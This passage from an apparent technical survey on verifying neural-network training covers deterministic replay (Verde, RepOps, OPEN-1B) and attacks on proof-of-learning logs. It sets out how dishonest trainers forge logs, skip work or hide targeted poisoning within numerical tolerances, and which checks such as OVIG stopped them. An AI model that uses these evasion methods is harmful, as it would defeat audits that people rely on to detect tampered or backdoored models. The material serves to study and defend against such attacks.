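A dishonest trainer could also exploit the log, because the auditor's published rule follows the logged rounding direction without testing whether the auditor's own value lies near a rounding boundary. The trainer could therefore nudge the last digit of many values by logging the wrong direction. The auditor could add such a test or reject a log that causes far more than the usual 20 or so corrections per step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings, so it cannot plant a backdoor of its choice this way. They leave open what else a manipulated log might achieve.

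### Adding in the same order everywhere

Arun and colleagues prevent the differences with RepOps, the library of operations they wrote for Verde, which performs additions in the same order on every machine. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum of products, so a GPU can still calculate all the entries in parallel as long as it adds the products within each entry in a fixed order.

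This method needs no log, but it slows training. With 32-bit numbers, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer than with ordinary PyTorch on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning the eight-billion-parameter version took 126% longer on an A100 with more memory. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, took 258–312% longer, because small matrices leave more of the GPU idle when the order of addition is fixed. Verde requires two providers to do the same training, so training the one-billion-parameter model on A100s takes 3.3 times as much computation as a single ordinary run.

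Verde depends on this exactness, since its referee treats any difference between two providers as evidence that one of them is wrong. Suppose two providers have each trained the same model for 1,024 steps, and one of them made an error in step 700. Both saved a checkpoint every 32 steps, and their final hashes differ. The referee finds the error as follows:

1. Each provider sends the hashes of its 32 checkpoints. They match up to step 672 and differ at step 704, so the first difference arose somewhere in steps 673–704.
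2. Both providers rerun those 32 steps and hash the state after each one. The hashes match up to step 699 and differ at step 700.
3. Both rerun step 700 and send a hash for every operation in it, including those that compute the gradient and update the weights. The referee confirms that each list combines into the hash the provider already sent for step 700, so neither can change its account now. The referee then looks for the first operation on which the lists differ.
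4. Both disclose the details of that operation. If they describe different operations, the referee consults the client's specification of the model. If they list different inputs, it compares these with the earlier results, on which both providers agreed. If only the outputs differ, it recomputes the operation.

Each provider reruns 33 of the 1,024 steps (3.2%), and the referee recomputes at most one operation. Srivastava and colleagues also search for the first difference, but they halve the range each round, which takes ten rounds when each of the 1,024 steps has a hash. Arun and colleagues send many hashes in each round because hashes are tiny and extra rounds take time. They also avoid hashing a large model after every step of the original run.

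Gensyn, where most of Verde's designers work, already uses Verde in Judge, which lets people verify evaluations for a prediction market, according to the company's *Verde Verification System In Production*. The version that Arun and colleagues published in 2025 could not yet handle the training of large models, because it could reproduce a computation only if each provider used a single GPU.

### OPEN-1B

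Gensyn extended the method to a cluster and in September 2026 released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100 GPUs in six machines. They published the training data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. They also released a program that lets anyone replay a step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or a CPU.

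An auditor with a single device has to process the same batches as the cluster, so Donaghy and colleagues define a single stream of text that depends only on the dataset and the seed. Seeded random draws determine the source of each document and the order of documents within each source. The software joins the documents and cuts the text into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With R GPUs, window m goes to GPU m mod R. Adding GPUs therefore changes which GPU processes a window but not which windows belong to a step.

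All other random numbers follow a similar rule. Each one depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so how a GPU divides the work among its threads doesn't affect the result. On every device, RepOps also uses the same rounding convention and sets very small numbers to zero, because Apple's GPUs already set them to zero.

The auditor also has to add the gradients in the cluster's order. For most of the run, each GPU processed six small batches per step and added up their gradients. The eight GPUs in a machine then added theirs in numerical order. Finally, the six machines combined their sums in pairs:

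((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6)

Standard communication software chooses a summation order that depends on the number of GPUs and how they are connected. Donaghy and colleagues found that a sum on one device matched the standard software's result to about one part in 100 billion, which is not close enough to produce identical hashes.

The replay program processes all 288 small batches one after another, as if it were each of the 48 GPUs in turn. It adds the gradients in the order above and needs only a few partial sums at once, so the step fits on one device. It then updates the weights, and the auditor compares the result with the published hash, which covers the data, the weights, the optimizer state and the gradients.

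In some parts of the model, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Most of its matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers, whose sums are the same in any order. Donaghy and colleagues use fixed-point numbers for one gradient in the attention mechanism, and these sums don't depend on order either.

### How much of OPEN-1B have outsiders checked?

To check step 12,350, an auditor loads the checkpoint from step 12,300 and replays 50 steps. The auditor can also use the hashes along the way to check the other 49 steps, so replaying the whole interval up to the next checkpoint makes sense.

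If one H100 works an eighth as fast as a machine with eight of them, replaying a typical step takes it about 15 minutes, and replaying an interval of 100 steps takes about a day. A home computer would need longer. Replaying the entire run would take a single H100 about 880 days, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors share the work.

As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published how many steps outsiders had audited. Donaghy and colleagues report checks they ran themselves. Technical problems interrupted the run, so they completed it in seven segments. After each interruption, they resumed from the latest checkpoint and compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the first attempt. These comparisons used the same kind of GPU, so they confirm determinism but provide little evidence about other hardware.

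The audit fraction φ from outside checks is therefore unknown. If ten volunteers each replayed a different one of the 810 intervals, chosen at random, they would have a 1.2% chance of finding a single tampered step. Because replays are exact, anyone with a suitable computer can check a reported mismatch, so a false accusation would soon be disproved.

Auditors also depend on Gensyn's RepOps library, which is proprietary. If the library contained a hidden flaw, a replay using it would reproduce the flaw and the hashes would still match. Auditors can't rely on the latest version either. An update to Gensyn's related software for running models changed the exact output of one operation, and the company warns that some older results may no longer pass verification.

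### What OPEN-1B's reproducibility costs

Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture with ordinary PyTorch and measured how many tokens per second each version processed:

| Machines with eight GPUs | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | RepOps, 8-bit, with hashing | PyTorch's lead over 8-bit RepOps without hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 | 40,000 | 6.8× |
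| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 | 82,700 | 74,900 | 6.5× |
| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 | 159,700 | 132,700 | 5.8× |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 | 169,400 | 5.2× |

The gap narrows with more machines mainly because the slow network between them held PyTorch back more, so the narrowing is weak evidence of how the two would compare on a faster network.

The final column also understates how long the released run took, because that run computed a hash after every step. Hashing took about six seconds per step, or 21% of the time on six machines. With hashing, OPEN-1B's training was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The run lasted 29.5 days, and the GPUs spent 27.8 of those days training. PyTorch would have needed about four days at the measured speed. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the data on the machines' CPUs and expect to save nearly all of those six seconds by moving the hashing to the GPUs.

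Comparing the speed of 8-bit RepOps with that of 16-bit PyTorch understates the drawbacks of RepOps. When both used 16-bit numbers, RepOps was 12.2 times slower on one machine and 8.8 times slower on six. Donaghy and colleagues chose 8-bit training to recover some of that speed, but the model was slightly worse, with a loss about 0.2 higher than the PyTorch version's after 400 billion tokens.

Donaghy and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown than the 67% that Arun and colleagues found for a Llama model of similar size. Much of the difference probably comes from the baselines. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch using 32-bit numbers, while Donaghy and colleagues compared it with PyTorch using 16-bit numbers and further optimisations, which is closer to how companies train large models.

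### What a laboratory pays on identical chips

A laboratory that checks its own cluster can replay the work on the same type of chip with the same software, so determinism is enough. The results don't have to match those from different hardware, such as an Apple computer. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry, partly because it helps engineers find the cause of unstable runs.

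Most operations in a large language model are easy to make deterministic. A matrix multiplication in training is usually big enough to keep the whole GPU busy without splitting individual sums among groups of threads. The exception is computing the gradient in attention, where many groups of threads contribute to the same number. The fastest method adds each contribution as soon as it is ready. The deterministic method is slower because it adds them in a fixed order, so some groups have to wait for others.

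In FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation, the deterministic mode processes up to 37.9% less data per second in this part of the computation. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4. Qiang and colleagues reduced the waiting by changing the order of the work. In one of their schedules, each group starts with a different block of data and then cycles through the others, so the groups rarely need to add to the same number at once. On H800 GPUs, their schedules made the deterministic computation up to 1.28 times faster. The gain was 2–10% for a complete layer of a language model, which includes operations that were already deterministic.

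These measurements allow only a rough estimate of the slowdown for a whole run, because Qiang and colleagues timed complete layers only to compare one deterministic schedule with another. An operation that loses 37.9% of its speed takes 61% longer. If that operation makes up a fifth of an ordinary training step, the step takes about 12% longer, or about 7% longer if the loss is 25%.

The replay must also add the gradients in the same order as the original run. That is fairly easy if the laboratory checks one worker-step at a time, because it needs only a group of GPUs arranged like that worker's. To replay a whole step on fewer GPUs than the original run used, the laboratory also needs ordered communication like OPEN-1B's. Donaghy and colleagues found that, with their method, combining the gradients took 1.13 times as long as usual on two machines, 1.59 times on four and 3.54 times on six.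 The slowdown was much larger on six because the method works best when the number of machines is a power of two.

With six machines, the ordered version took 2.8 seconds instead of 0.8. The two extra seconds lengthen one of OPEN-1B's slow steps by less than a tenth, but an ordinary PyTorch step took only 4.2 seconds. A laboratory would want a faster network or a better method before using the ordered version in a normal run.

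Determinism slows every step of the laboratory's training run, including the steps it never replays. But the slowdown is only about a tenth, far less than OPEN-1B's factor of five to seven. An outside auditor who can rent the same type of chip and run the same software can also benefit from this faster method. Full reproducibility is worth the larger slowdown mainly when auditors have to use whatever hardware they own.

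## How were proof-of-learning logs spoofed, and which repairs hold?

A verifier who can't replay training exactly has to accept small differences, and a forger can use that tolerance to get a fake log accepted. The first successful attack on proof-of-learning appeared in 2021, the same year as the scheme. In most published attacks, the forger has stolen someone else's finished weights and wants to produce a log that leads to them with less computation than training would take. A dishonest worker has a different aim but can exploit some of the same weaknesses.

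### Altered data and closely spaced checkpoints

Jia and colleagues assumed that a forger may modify the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues exploited this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. A slight change to an image changes the gradient computed from it, so a forger can choose the weights first and then alter the images until their gradients fit those weights.

Their simplest attack trains a fresh model for a while, then uses an altered batch to jump to the stolen weights in one step. It mostly failed. On CIFAR-10, the forged log took about as long to make as an honest log, and its reproduction error was 0.28 in Euclidean distance, compared with 0.033 for the honest log.

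The close-checkpoint attack avoids a jump by keeping neighbouring checkpoints closer together than the tolerance δ. The forger spaces checkpoints evenly between some starting weights and the stolen ones, and alters the images until each training step barely moves the weights. A verifier who replays an interval ends up close to the interval's starting weights, and so within δ of the next checkpoint. In one test, altering the images reduced the squared size of the gradient from 61 to 0.12.

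The starting weights still have to pass the test for random initialisation, which checks the distribution of the weights in each layer but not their positions. Zhang and colleagues could therefore rearrange random weights to resemble the stolen ones, which shortened the distance the forged log had to cover.

By their count, each forged step takes 31 gradient computations. Honest training took 78,000 steps with one computation each, so the forgery saves work if its log has fewer than about 2,500 steps. On CIFAR-10, a little over 1,000 steps were enough, which is about 40% of the honest computation. A faster version alters all 100 batches of an interval together. The table gives the log lengths, in steps, at which each version passed and also took less time than training:

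| Dataset | Altering one batch at a time | Altering a whole interval |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| Ten classes of ImageNet, a photo collection | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Zhang and colleagues also found that the attack worked when the forger's dataset had no images in common with the owner's, so a verifier can't rely on comparing the two to find altered copies. Checking the accuracy of intermediate models didn't help either, because the forger could make accuracy rise as in a normal run.

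### Did the attack depend on loose settings?

In their reply, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Congyu Fang and the designers of proof-of-learning agreed that the scheme was insecure but objected to the evidence.

Fang and colleagues could not get the one-jump attack to converge, and they say that Zhang and colleagues described it without evaluating it. Zhang and colleagues' paper does report results for the attack, but they are poor enough to support the view that it doesn't work. Fang and colleagues argue that it fails because a forger has too few values to adjust, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 and a gradient of the small ResNet-20 has 270,000. But the attack alters a whole batch, and a batch of 128 images has 393,216 values, more than the gradient. The argument is more convincing for ResNet-50, which has millions of weights.

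Fang and colleagues object to the settings Zhang and colleagues used for the close-checkpoint attack, because the verifier, not the forger, should choose them. On CIFAR-100, those settings were a checkpoint interval of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, which is a tenth of the distance between two unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues made both values ten times smaller, the attack no longer converged.

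According to their paper, the 100-step interval Zhang and colleagues used was already stricter than the whole epoch, or 390 steps, that Jia and colleagues had recommended. Fang and colleagues' own figures also show the attack passing on both datasets at a tolerance of 0.008, which makes their objection less clear-cut. The fairest reading is that Zhang and colleagues broke the scheme as its designers had recommended using it, and that a verifier could have stopped them with shorter intervals. An interval of 10 steps instead of 100 would require ten times as many checkpoints.

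The two teams also disagree about how much work the attack takes. Fang and colleagues timed the published code and put the work at about 144 gradient computations per forged step. At that rate, forging would take less work than training only for logs of fewer than about 540 steps, which is too few to pass verification on CIFAR-10. But Zhang and colleagues' timings on that dataset imply only about 20 gradient computations per step, since forging 4,000 steps took as long as training. Neither paper explains the difference.

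### Updates too small to check

Fang and colleagues then found an attack that needs no altered images. The log includes the learning rate, and a forger can enter a value close to zero. Each replayed step then barely changes the weights, whatever the data.

In a toy example, suppose the stolen weight is 4.0, the forger starts from 5.0 and the tolerance is 0.01. The forger logs 200 intervals, each of which lowers the weight by 0.005. A verifier who replays the first interval gets 5.000 instead of the logged 4.995 and accepts it. Checking all 200 intervals would not help, because every difference is only 0.005.

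Forging a log takes much less computation than honest training. Fang and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on a batch. An honest training step takes about three, because computing the gradient counts as two more. Ten honest steps therefore take about 30, while inventing a checkpoint takes at most one. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the forged logs passed even though the verifier checked every update.

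Shorter intervals don't stop this attack. They let the verifier lower δ, but they also let the forger spread the same distance over more checkpoints. The shortest possible interval is a single step, for which Jia and colleagues measured an honest error of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, on a scale where 1 is the distance between unrelated models. If the forger's starting weights are at a distance of 1 from the stolen ones, spreading that distance over 78,000 steps makes each jump 0.000013. That is nearly 80 times smaller than the honest error, so any fixed δ that accepts honest steps also accepts the forged ones.

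Fang and colleagues therefore propose a tolerance that shrinks with the update. If g is the logged update and g′ the recomputed one, the verifier accepts the interval only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. In the toy example, g has a length of 0.005 and g′ a length of almost zero, so the limit is almost zero and the log fails. With α = 1, this rule rejected both the tiny-update forgeries and those of Zhang and colleagues. An honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual still passed in all five runs.

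But α = 1 is too loose for checking a worker, because it accepts a logged update that points up to 60 degrees away from the correct one. It also lets a worker skip almost half of an interval. Suppose an interval has 100 steps of equal length in the same direction, and the worker does only 60. The logged update is 40 steps too short, which is within the limit of 60 steps, so the interval passes. At α = 0.1, the worker would have to do at least 91 steps, and the largest possible angle would be about 6 degrees. A verifier should therefore set α only slightly above the relative error of honest replays.

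### Decoys for the largest-update rule

Jia and colleagues' verifier checks only the Q largest updates in each epoch. In Fang and colleagues' decoy attack, the forger really trains for Q intervals per epoch, using a high learning rate, and invents the other intervals, keeping their updates smaller than the real ones. In tests with Q = 5, the verifier selected only the real intervals every time.

With s steps per interval and B steps per epoch, Fang and colleagues put the work at

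forward passes per step = 3sQ/B + 1

For Q = 5, s = 10 and B = 390, the formula gives 150/390 + 1, or about 1.4 forward passes per step, compared with 3 for honest training. This overstates the forger's work, because the formula counts one invented set of weights for every step, while the log needs only one per checkpoint. An epoch has 39 checkpoint intervals. The five genuine ones take 31 forward passes each and the other 34 take one each, for a total of 189. Honest training takes 1,170, so the forgery needs about 16% of the work.

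A selection rule is safe if it always picks at least one invalid update when the log contains any. Fang and colleagues call such a selection representative and say that nobody knows how to find one smaller than the whole log. Selecting updates by size isn't safe, because the size of one update doesn't indicate whether the others are valid.

Random selection doesn't need to be representative in this sense. If the verifier drew five of the 39 intervals at random, the chance of getting exactly the five genuine ones would be 1 in 575,757. This repair therefore works against a thief, who has to invent most of the log, but not against a worker who tampers with a single interval. The comparison must also reject invented intervals, and with a fixed δ it would still accept tiny updates.

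All the successful forgeries contain steps that real training would not produce. Fang and colleagues also looked for a log in which every step is genuine but which still takes less work than training. They tried three approaches:

- Choosing the order of real examples. None of the examples they tested moved an unrelated model closer to the stolen one, either at the start or after 200 epochs of training.
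- Inventing data that leads to the stolen weights. Training the model and approaching the stolen weights usually pulled in opposite directions.
- Using a custom optimizer that steers towards the stolen weights. The distance shrank steadily but was still large after as much computation as an honest run.

They found no such log, but they could not prove that none exists. The question matters mainly for ownership disputes.

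### What a commitment has to contain

Fang and colleagues recommend that the trainer commit to all the training data, with a public timestamp, before the verifier chooses which intervals to check. A forger would then have to alter the data for the whole log, not just for those intervals.

None of this stops the tiny-update attack, which works with any data. A forger could commit to random numbers, so the commitment is much more useful if the verifier decides what it must contain. For example, a verifier who sets the learning rate can reject a log with a rate near zero without replaying anything.

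Fixing the number of steps in the log also increases the computation needed to forge it. Zhang and colleagues saved work by forging a log with only a few thousand steps. If the log had to contain all 78,000 steps, altering the batches one at a time would take 31 times as much computation as honest training. Even the faster version of the attack took longer than training when the CIFAR-10 log had more than 6,000 steps.

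### Making forgery unprofitable

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, tried to make cheating unprofitable rather than catch every forgery. In their scheme, a blockchain pays people to train models and assigns each trainer a random seed that depends on the previous block and the trainer's identity, so the trainer can't choose the batches. The trainer commits to a hash of the weights after every stage, and the verifier repeats some stages chosen with secret random numbers. *SEDULity* builds on an earlier version of this design.

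Zhao and colleagues' claim that the assigned seeds replace the tolerance is only partly true. Jia and colleagues' log already listed every batch, so their tolerance was for rounding differences, which a seed cannot remove. In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that machines may round differently and suggest high precision with a very small tolerance. They ran their experiments on one computer, so different kinds of chip could not cause a mismatch. All the forgeries that affected every stage failed there, and Zhao and colleagues argue that the attacks of Zhang and Fang would fail for the same reason. On mixed hardware, the scheme would need a method for exact replay or a carefully chosen tolerance.

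Zhao and colleagues also deal with lazy verifiers. If the scheme works and nobody cheats, a verifier earns the most by approving every log without looking at it. The trainer therefore has to use one of two alternative seeds in secretly selected stages, which made up a fifth of all stages in the experiments. Verifiers earn a bonus for each such stage they identify and pay a penalty for each wrong answer.

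Because of this reward, a verifier who finds that a stage doesn't match the normal seed will try only one of the two alternatives. If that fails too, the verifier assumes that the trainer used the other one, because cheating is rare. A trainer who passes off a false stage as one of the special ones therefore has a 50% chance of getting away with it. With 50 checks among 1,000 stages, the trainer would have to falsify about 120 stages before the chance of detection reached 95%, which agrees with the earlier formula for φ = 5% and d = 50%.

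Checking 50 stages took each verifier 6.1% of the training time, and the experiments used five verifiers per job, so the five together took about 31%. Fewer checks are enough to deter someone who only wants the payment. If the reward is twice the computing cost and nobody else competes for the job, Zhao and colleagues' theorems require 31 checks without a deposit, or two with a deposit as large as the reward.

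The theorems don't cover a trainer who benefits from damaging the model. For that case, Zhao and colleagues suggest that verifiers also prioritize stages with unusually large updates. This suggestion has the same weakness as the largest-update rule.

### The same checkpoint from different data

A successful replay shows that the declared data could have produced the logged weights, but other data could have produced them too. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a hypothetical model owner who has to remove somebody's data from a model but would rather pretend that the data was never in it. The owner leaves the checkpoints unchanged but, in the log, replaces each batch that contained the data with another batch that has nearly the same gradient.

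Large batches make such substitutes easier to find because their average gradients are more alike. The variance of a batch's average gradient is σ²/b, where σ² is the variance for single examples and b is the number of examples in the batch. Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. With 1,000 examples per batch, a step on the substitute batch ended within about 0.000001 of the logged weights, before any allowance for hardware noise.

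*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how a model's owner could use a forged training history to deny having trained on a particular example. The method reuses substitute batches across many examples, which reduces the number of gradient computations about 1,700-fold for a dataset of 50,000. It also worked with momentum and with randomly mirrored images. It produced a valid forged history for at least 98.8% of the handwritten digits and 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 images.

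A trainer can't hide an outlier by logging a batch of ordinary examples in its place, because no such batch has a similar enough gradient. Kong and colleagues prove this for a simple linear classifier that trains on one example at a time. Poisoned examples that look very different from the rest of the data would probably be hard to hide for the same reason, but subtler ones might not be.

Thudi and colleagues don't consider their method an attack on proof-of-learning, because it requires the original log, which a thief doesn't have. A worker does have the log, but it gains little from a false history if the coordinator assigned the batches. It can't substitute other batches in the log, and its weights must match the result of training on the assigned ones to within the tolerance, whatever data it really used.

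A worker who can choose its own batches is more dangerous. In earlier research on data order, from which Thudi and colleagues took their idea, an attacker selected clean examples whose combined gradient imitated a poisoned one. Every example is genuine and every replay succeeds, but the model still learns something that is not in the data. To prevent this, the coordinator has to fix the order of the data as well as its content.

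Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for evidence beyond the gradients. A model fits an example unusually well for a short time after training on it, so a verifier can test whether a checkpoint shows this temporary memory of the batches that the log lists just before it. A checkpoint a forger placed between two sets of weights should not show it. They combined this test with a method for committing to the random seed in advance, and reported that their checks caught all attacks then known against proof-of-learning.

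Testing for memorisation takes much less computation than replaying the training, so it is useful for screening a whole log. But it is better at showing that the listed data was used than at revealing a few examples that the log leaves out. It is also poorly suited to checking one worker's contribution to a single step, because when 1,000 workers average their gradients, each worker's batch changes the weights so little that the model may not noticeably remember it.

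### Which attacks work for a worker with a fixed plan?

Most of the forgeries need a choice that a worker doesn't have if the coordinator fixes the starting weights, the data and its order, the learning rate and the number of steps:

| Attack | What the forger has to choose | If the coordinator fixes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| One jump with an altered batch | Data | Fails, because the data doesn't match the agreed hashes |
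| Close checkpoints with altered data | Data, starting weights, number of steps | Fails for the same reason |
| Tiny updates | Learning rate | Works only where the plan itself produces updates smaller than δ |
| Decoys for the largest-update rule | Learning rate | The worker can't create decoys, but can still tamper with intervals that the rule is unlikely to select |
| False data history | Batches in the log | Fails, because the coordinator knows the batches |

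Choosing which updates to check at random fixes the weakness of checking only the largest ones. The tiny-update attack is harder to rule out, because a worker doesn't need to falsify the learning rate if honest training already uses a very low one.

### When doing nothing passes

Training runs usually lower the learning rate towards the end. Suppose an early step moves the toy weight by 0.2, rounding causes errors of up to 0.002, and the verifier sets the tolerance δ to 0.004 for the whole run. Later, the learning rate falls to a hundredth of its original value, so an honest step moves the weight by only 0.002. A worker who returns the weight unchanged is then wrong by 0.002, which is half the tolerance. If each check covers a single step, the worker can do this for the rest of the run without being caught, even if the verifier checks every step.

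A fixed tolerance δ is likely to be too loose late in training. Zhang and colleagues observed that honest replay errors are usually larger early in training than later, and δ has to be large enough for the early steps. Jia and colleagues' rule of thumb, which sets δ to the average size of a few updates, is even riskier. If the verifier checks one step at a time, a worker could skip any step whose honest update is smaller than that average and still pass.

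The same problem can arise when workers report gradients. If the honest gradient is smaller than the tolerance δ, a worker can report zero and still pass the check. One missing gradient among 1,000 hardly affects the model, but the worker gets paid for work it didn't do. If many workers do the same, training slows down or stops.

The coordinator can test before the run whether a worker could pass the check by submitting its starting weights unchanged. It replays a few honest intervals from different stages of training and compares each interval's starting weights with its final weights. If the starting weights pass, the check can't distinguish work from no work at that stage.

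A relative tolerance solves the problem in the toy example. If the rounding error shrinks with the learning rate, it is still 1% of the update, so the verifier can set α to 0.02. The limit for a late step is then 0.00004 instead of 0.004, and a worker who does nothing fails. But some rounding errors don't shrink with the update. If a checkpoint stores its weights at low precision, the rounding error depends on the size of the weights and can be larger than a late update. The verifier then needs more precise checkpoints or longer intervals, so that more updates add up between checkpoints. With exact replay, a worker who does nothing passes only if the honest update is zero.

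## How much tampering can hide inside the allowed numerical difference?

A saboteur can exploit the tolerance more effectively by pushing the weights in a direction he chooses than by returning them unchanged. How far he can push them depends on the tolerance, which the verifier must set high enough for honest workers to pass.

Suppose an honest replay usually differs from the original by 0.001, but in one step out of 1,000 it differs by 0.01. With a limit of 0.002, an honest worker who faces 500 single-step checks has a 39% chance of failing at least one. With a limit of 0.011, honest workers pass, but a dishonest worker can be wrong by ten times the usual rounding difference in every step. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* reports that rare steps in real training produced differences about ten times larger than the rest.

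Jia and colleagues found that honest replay errors grow between checkpoints, so a verifier has to allow a larger difference over 2,000 steps than over a single step. A saboteur can then put the whole allowed difference into one step.

A verifier could calculate the limit from the rules of computer arithmetic instead of measuring it. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches when running finished models. Calculated limits allow for the worst case, in which rounding errors add up, but in practice the errors largely cancel. For language models, the limits measured on four types of GPU were therefore 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones.

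Yao and colleagues then altered a model's intermediate results as far as the limits allowed, to try to change its answer. Under the worst-case limits, up to 58.6% of attempts worked on the language model BERT-large. A tighter calculation that allows for some cancellation stopped every attempt on BERT-large, but up to 2.4% still worked on the larger Qwen3-8B. Under the measured limits, no attempt worked on any of the three models tested, even when the limits were tripled, and no honest run failed.

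### One distance for millions of numbers

Proof-of-learning reduces the difference between two checkpoints to a single distance. Suppose a model has four weights, an honest replay is off by 0.01 in each of them, and the verifier sets δ to 0.02:

| | Difference in each weight | Euclidean distance | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest worker | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Saboteur | 0.02, 0, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

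The honest worker and the saboteur both pass, although the saboteur has changed one weight by twice the usual error. With n weights, he can change a single weight by √n times the usual error. For 25 million weights, that is 5,000 times the usual error.

A limit on the largest difference would catch this saboteur, but it is too loose if honest workers' errors vary between weights. If three weights are usually off by 0.01 and the fourth by 0.10, the limit has to be at least 0.10, which lets a saboteur change all four weights by that much. A verifier can catch both kinds of tampering by sorting the differences by size and setting separate limits at several positions, such as the middle and the top.

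### How OVIG compares two checkpoints

Su and colleagues use such percentile limits in OVIG, which they published in June 2026 and revised in September. An audit runs as follows:

1. The model's owner publishes hashes of the initial model and the data, together with the complete training plan and the limits.
2. The worker trains and keeps a checkpoint every s steps. Each checkpoint ends one interval and starts the next. The first must match the published model and the last must match the model the worker returns. The worker then publishes the root of a hash tree over all checkpoints.
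3. A public random value selects a share φ of the intervals. Each of five verifiers loads the starting checkpoint of every selected interval and reruns the s steps.
4. Each verifier now has two versions of the final weights, its own and the worker's. It computes the gradient at both, using the same batch, and takes the difference for each entry.
5. It sorts these differences and compares 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, with their limits. It does this for the absolute differences and again for the differences relative to the size of the gradient. If any percentile exceeds its limit, the verifier rejects the interval. The worker passes only if a majority of the verifiers accept.

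Su and colleagues set the limits by replaying honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They recorded the largest difference for each gradient entry, took the percentiles of these maxima and multiplied them by three.

Before tripling, these limits wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. That rate was for the image generator Stable Diffusion, with limits calibrated on the first 100 steps of a run and checked on the next 3,000. The 1.1% rejection rate after a change of dataset occurred when limits calibrated on mathematics problems were applied to training on general instructions. In the reverse case, the limits rejected no honest steps.

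Numerical differences in honest work were larger early in training, so limits calibrated on early steps rarely cause false rejections later. But those limits are looser than necessary for the rest of the run, which leaves more room for tampering.

### The attacks OVIG stopped

Su and colleagues first tested four shortcuts on the four-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B, BERT-large, Stable Diffusion and the image classifier ResNet-152. The worker left out one of the ten parts of a batch, reused an old gradient, calculated with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, or altered the input slightly, for example by changing one word or part of a word. In each test, the researchers tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals, and the verifier rejected all 200 and none of the other 800.

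For single-step intervals, the differences exceeded the limits by average factors of about 700 to 2.4 million. A verifier who worries only about lazy workers could therefore use much looser limits. The results for longer intervals, up to 4,000 steps, are harder to interpret because Su and colleagues don't specify how many steps of an interval they altered, and one altered step among 2,000 is harder to catch than 2,000 altered steps.

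Their other attack is closer to sabotage. The worker computes the correct gradient and also a gradient that would teach the model a chosen wrong answer, and then trains on

G_normal + λ · G_target

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the attack. For each verification method, Su and colleagues searched for the largest λ that would pass. They picked 100 examples that the model answered correctly but only narrowly preferred the right answer to the runner-up, and they tried to make the runner-up win after 100 steps of tampered training.

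With no check, the attack succeeded on 86% of the examples for Qwen3-4B and on all of them for BERT-large and ResNet-152. It never succeeded under OVIG, which limited λ to around one millionth on Qwen3-4B. Choi and colleagues' memorisation test allowed a λ of around 1, and the attack again succeeded on 86% of the examples.

Testing the finished model wouldn't have revealed the tampering either. Su and colleagues attacked ten examples in runs of 10,000 steps, tampering with 100 steps for each example. All ten attacks succeeded, while ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06% and Qwen3-4B's rose by 0.024 percentage points.

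### Distance tests over longer intervals

Su and colleagues also ran the targeted attack against a version of proof-of-learning's test. It measures the Euclidean distance between the two sets of final weights and accepts anything up to the largest honest distance seen during calibration. The attack succeeded more often as the intervals grew longer:

| Steps per interval | 1 | 10 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
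|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance test, Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| Distance test, BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Distance test, ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OVIG, all three models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even for single steps on Qwen3-4B, where neither test let the attack succeed, the distance test allowed λ to be about 100 times larger.

OVIG differs from the distance test by using percentiles instead of a single distance and comparing gradients instead of weights. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which matters more. Proof-of-learning also permits other distances, including the largest single difference, which Su and colleagues didn't test. They also didn't test a tolerance that shrinks as the update gets smaller. The results are evidence against a fixed Euclidean tolerance over long intervals, but a better weight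 comparison might work well.

### Tampering that leaves the gradient unchanged

Su and colleagues compare gradients because equally large changes to the weights can have very different effects on the loss. For a small change in the weights,

difference in gradient ≈ H · change in weights

where H, the Hessian matrix, describes how the gradient responds to each weight. A change that strongly affects training on the comparison batch therefore stands out. But if H is zero in some direction, the worker can change the weights in that direction without affecting the gradient.

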